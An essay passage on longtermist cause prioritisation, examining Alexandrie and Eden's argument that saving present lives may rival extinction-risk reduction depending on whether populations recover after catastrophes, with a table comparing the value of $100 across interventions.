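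Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about which values should shape a civilisation. One participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, observed that preventing extinction therefore attracts more allies, while work on values is more neglected. Neglected work can offer better opportunities, but Greaves and Tarsney find work on values crowded if we count everyone who has ever tried to spread a religion or reform a state.

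Whether we can help future generations this way depends on why we can't lower the risk. If the danger were something like vacuum decay, we couldn't do anything about it, but we could still write better treaties. But if we can't lower the risk because we can't predict what governments and new technologies will do, we will have the same trouble predicting what our treaties will do.

### Whether the population recovers

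The remaining possibility is to help people who are alive now. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), later a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden argue that this could help future generations as much as preventing extinction would. They accept that future lives count fully and that there will probably be a vast number of them. But they question whether the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would eventually restore the population, as Parfit assumes in his comparison of the two nuclear wars.

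They begin with governments that care only about people now alive. Such governments would divide their spending so that the last million dollars saved equally many present lives whichever danger it went to. A donor who also cares about future people can then compare dangers by a single ratio. She divides the share of all present and future lives that a catastrophe would cost by the share of present lives it would cost. For extinction both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. Take a catastrophe that kills half of humanity. If the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If the population stays half as large as it would have been, the ratio is 1, and if it ends up 60% smaller, the ratio is 1.2. (An online summary by Alexandrie accidentally reverses this, and says that recovery pushes the ratio above 1.)

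Real governments don't divide their spending so neatly. If Posner is right that people neglect dangers with no historical record, the last million dollars spent on preventing extinction probably saves more present lives than the last million spent on floods. Preventing extinction could then deserve priority even if the ratios were equal. But the ratio still isolates the question of recovery, to which Alexandrie and Eden apply three models of how people decide to have children.

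In the first, social custom determines how many children people want, so survivors of a disaster would have families of the usual size. The population would never catch up, and the ratio would be 1 for disasters of every size.

The second model comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and can support more children, so the population grows until the land is full again. Only this model, of the three, clearly supports the usual argument for putting the prevention of extinction first. It fits modern history badly, since people in rich countries have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did.

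In the third, by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh children against other things they could buy. A disaster that spares factories and farms makes workers scarce and raises their wages, as the Black Death apparently did in Europe. Higher wages help people afford children, but parents also lose more pay when they take time away from work. With the figures Alexandrie and Eden use, the population partly recovers after losing less than about 13%. After larger losses short of extinction, it shrinks further, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to rely on these numbers.

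The result is firmer for a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of its buildings and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population is permanently half the size it would have been. Malthus's model gives the same result if the war also ruins half of the farmland.

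### Saving lives that multiply

The same reasoning applies to gains. If saving a life permanently raises the population, it adds a tiny fraction to every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $5,000. To keep capital per person steady, as the Barro-Becker model requires, they add $40,000 of investment for each person saved. At $45,000 per life, each $100 raises the population by about one part in 3.6 trillion. If *N* is 10²⁴, that adds 275 billion lives, over a thousand times as many as the same money would save through stronger health systems.

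We can express this without choosing a value for *N*. If the gain is permanent, raising the value of every later generation by one part in 3.6 trillion is worth as much as lowering extinction risk by one in 3.6 trillion. The table ranks several uses of $100 in this way. The figures for the crisis network combine the nuclear forecasts with Ord's ratio and are probably too high.

| Use of $100 | Equivalent fall in extinction risk |
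|---|---|
| Crisis network, on the experts' forecasts | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Bednets alone, if custom determines family size | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Work on artificial intelligence, on Greaves and MacAskill's guess | 10⁻¹² |
| Crisis network, on the superforecasters' forecasts | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Bednets with added capital | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Stronger health systems | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Remaining asteroid search | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

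Alexandrie and Eden compare their package only with asteroid detection and health systems. It does less well against work on artificial intelligence, which is about 3.6 times as effective if the guess about it is right. If that guess is ten times too high, the package is more effective. On these assumptions, saving lives today can compete with all but the most effective work to reduce extinction risk.

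The assumptions are demanding, though. Parents who lose a child may have another to reach the family size they want, in which case saving the first child adds nobody to the next generation. The Barro-Becker model must also hold for as long as humanity lasts, which Alexandrie and Eden find questionable. If the chance of that is only one in a thousand, and the gain otherwise fades quickly, their package is worth only slightly more than the health systems.

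The model also fits poorly with an *N* of 10²⁴, which depends on the chance that people will one day fill the solar system or the galaxy. If they did, resources would limit the population, as Malthus supposed, and saving a life today would make no lasting difference to the population's size. Alexandrie and Eden mention that resources might become scarce again if large families spread or machines multiply. They also concede that such futures might dominate the calculation because they would contain so many lives.

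Donors who expect such a future could instead try to increase the resources available. Alexandrie and Eden give the example of protecting farmland from permanent damage. They also cite Ord's estimate that each year we delay settling other galaxies, we permanently lose access to about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. With *N* at 10²⁴, $100 would match bednets if it brought settlement forward by four billionths of a second. But it is hard to name a project that would predictably have even that effect.

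The case for saving lives now is stronger if relatively few people will live in the future. Suppose Geruso and Spears are right that low birth rates will leave only about 25 billion people still to be born. If custom determines family size, each life saved now adds about three later ones, and bednets save a present or future life for roughly $1,200. If the population recovers instead, bednets have no lasting effect on its size. A donor who has found no other way to help future generations would then choose charities by their benefits to living people, and however much she cares about the future, she would give to the same ones as somebody who doesn't care about it at all.
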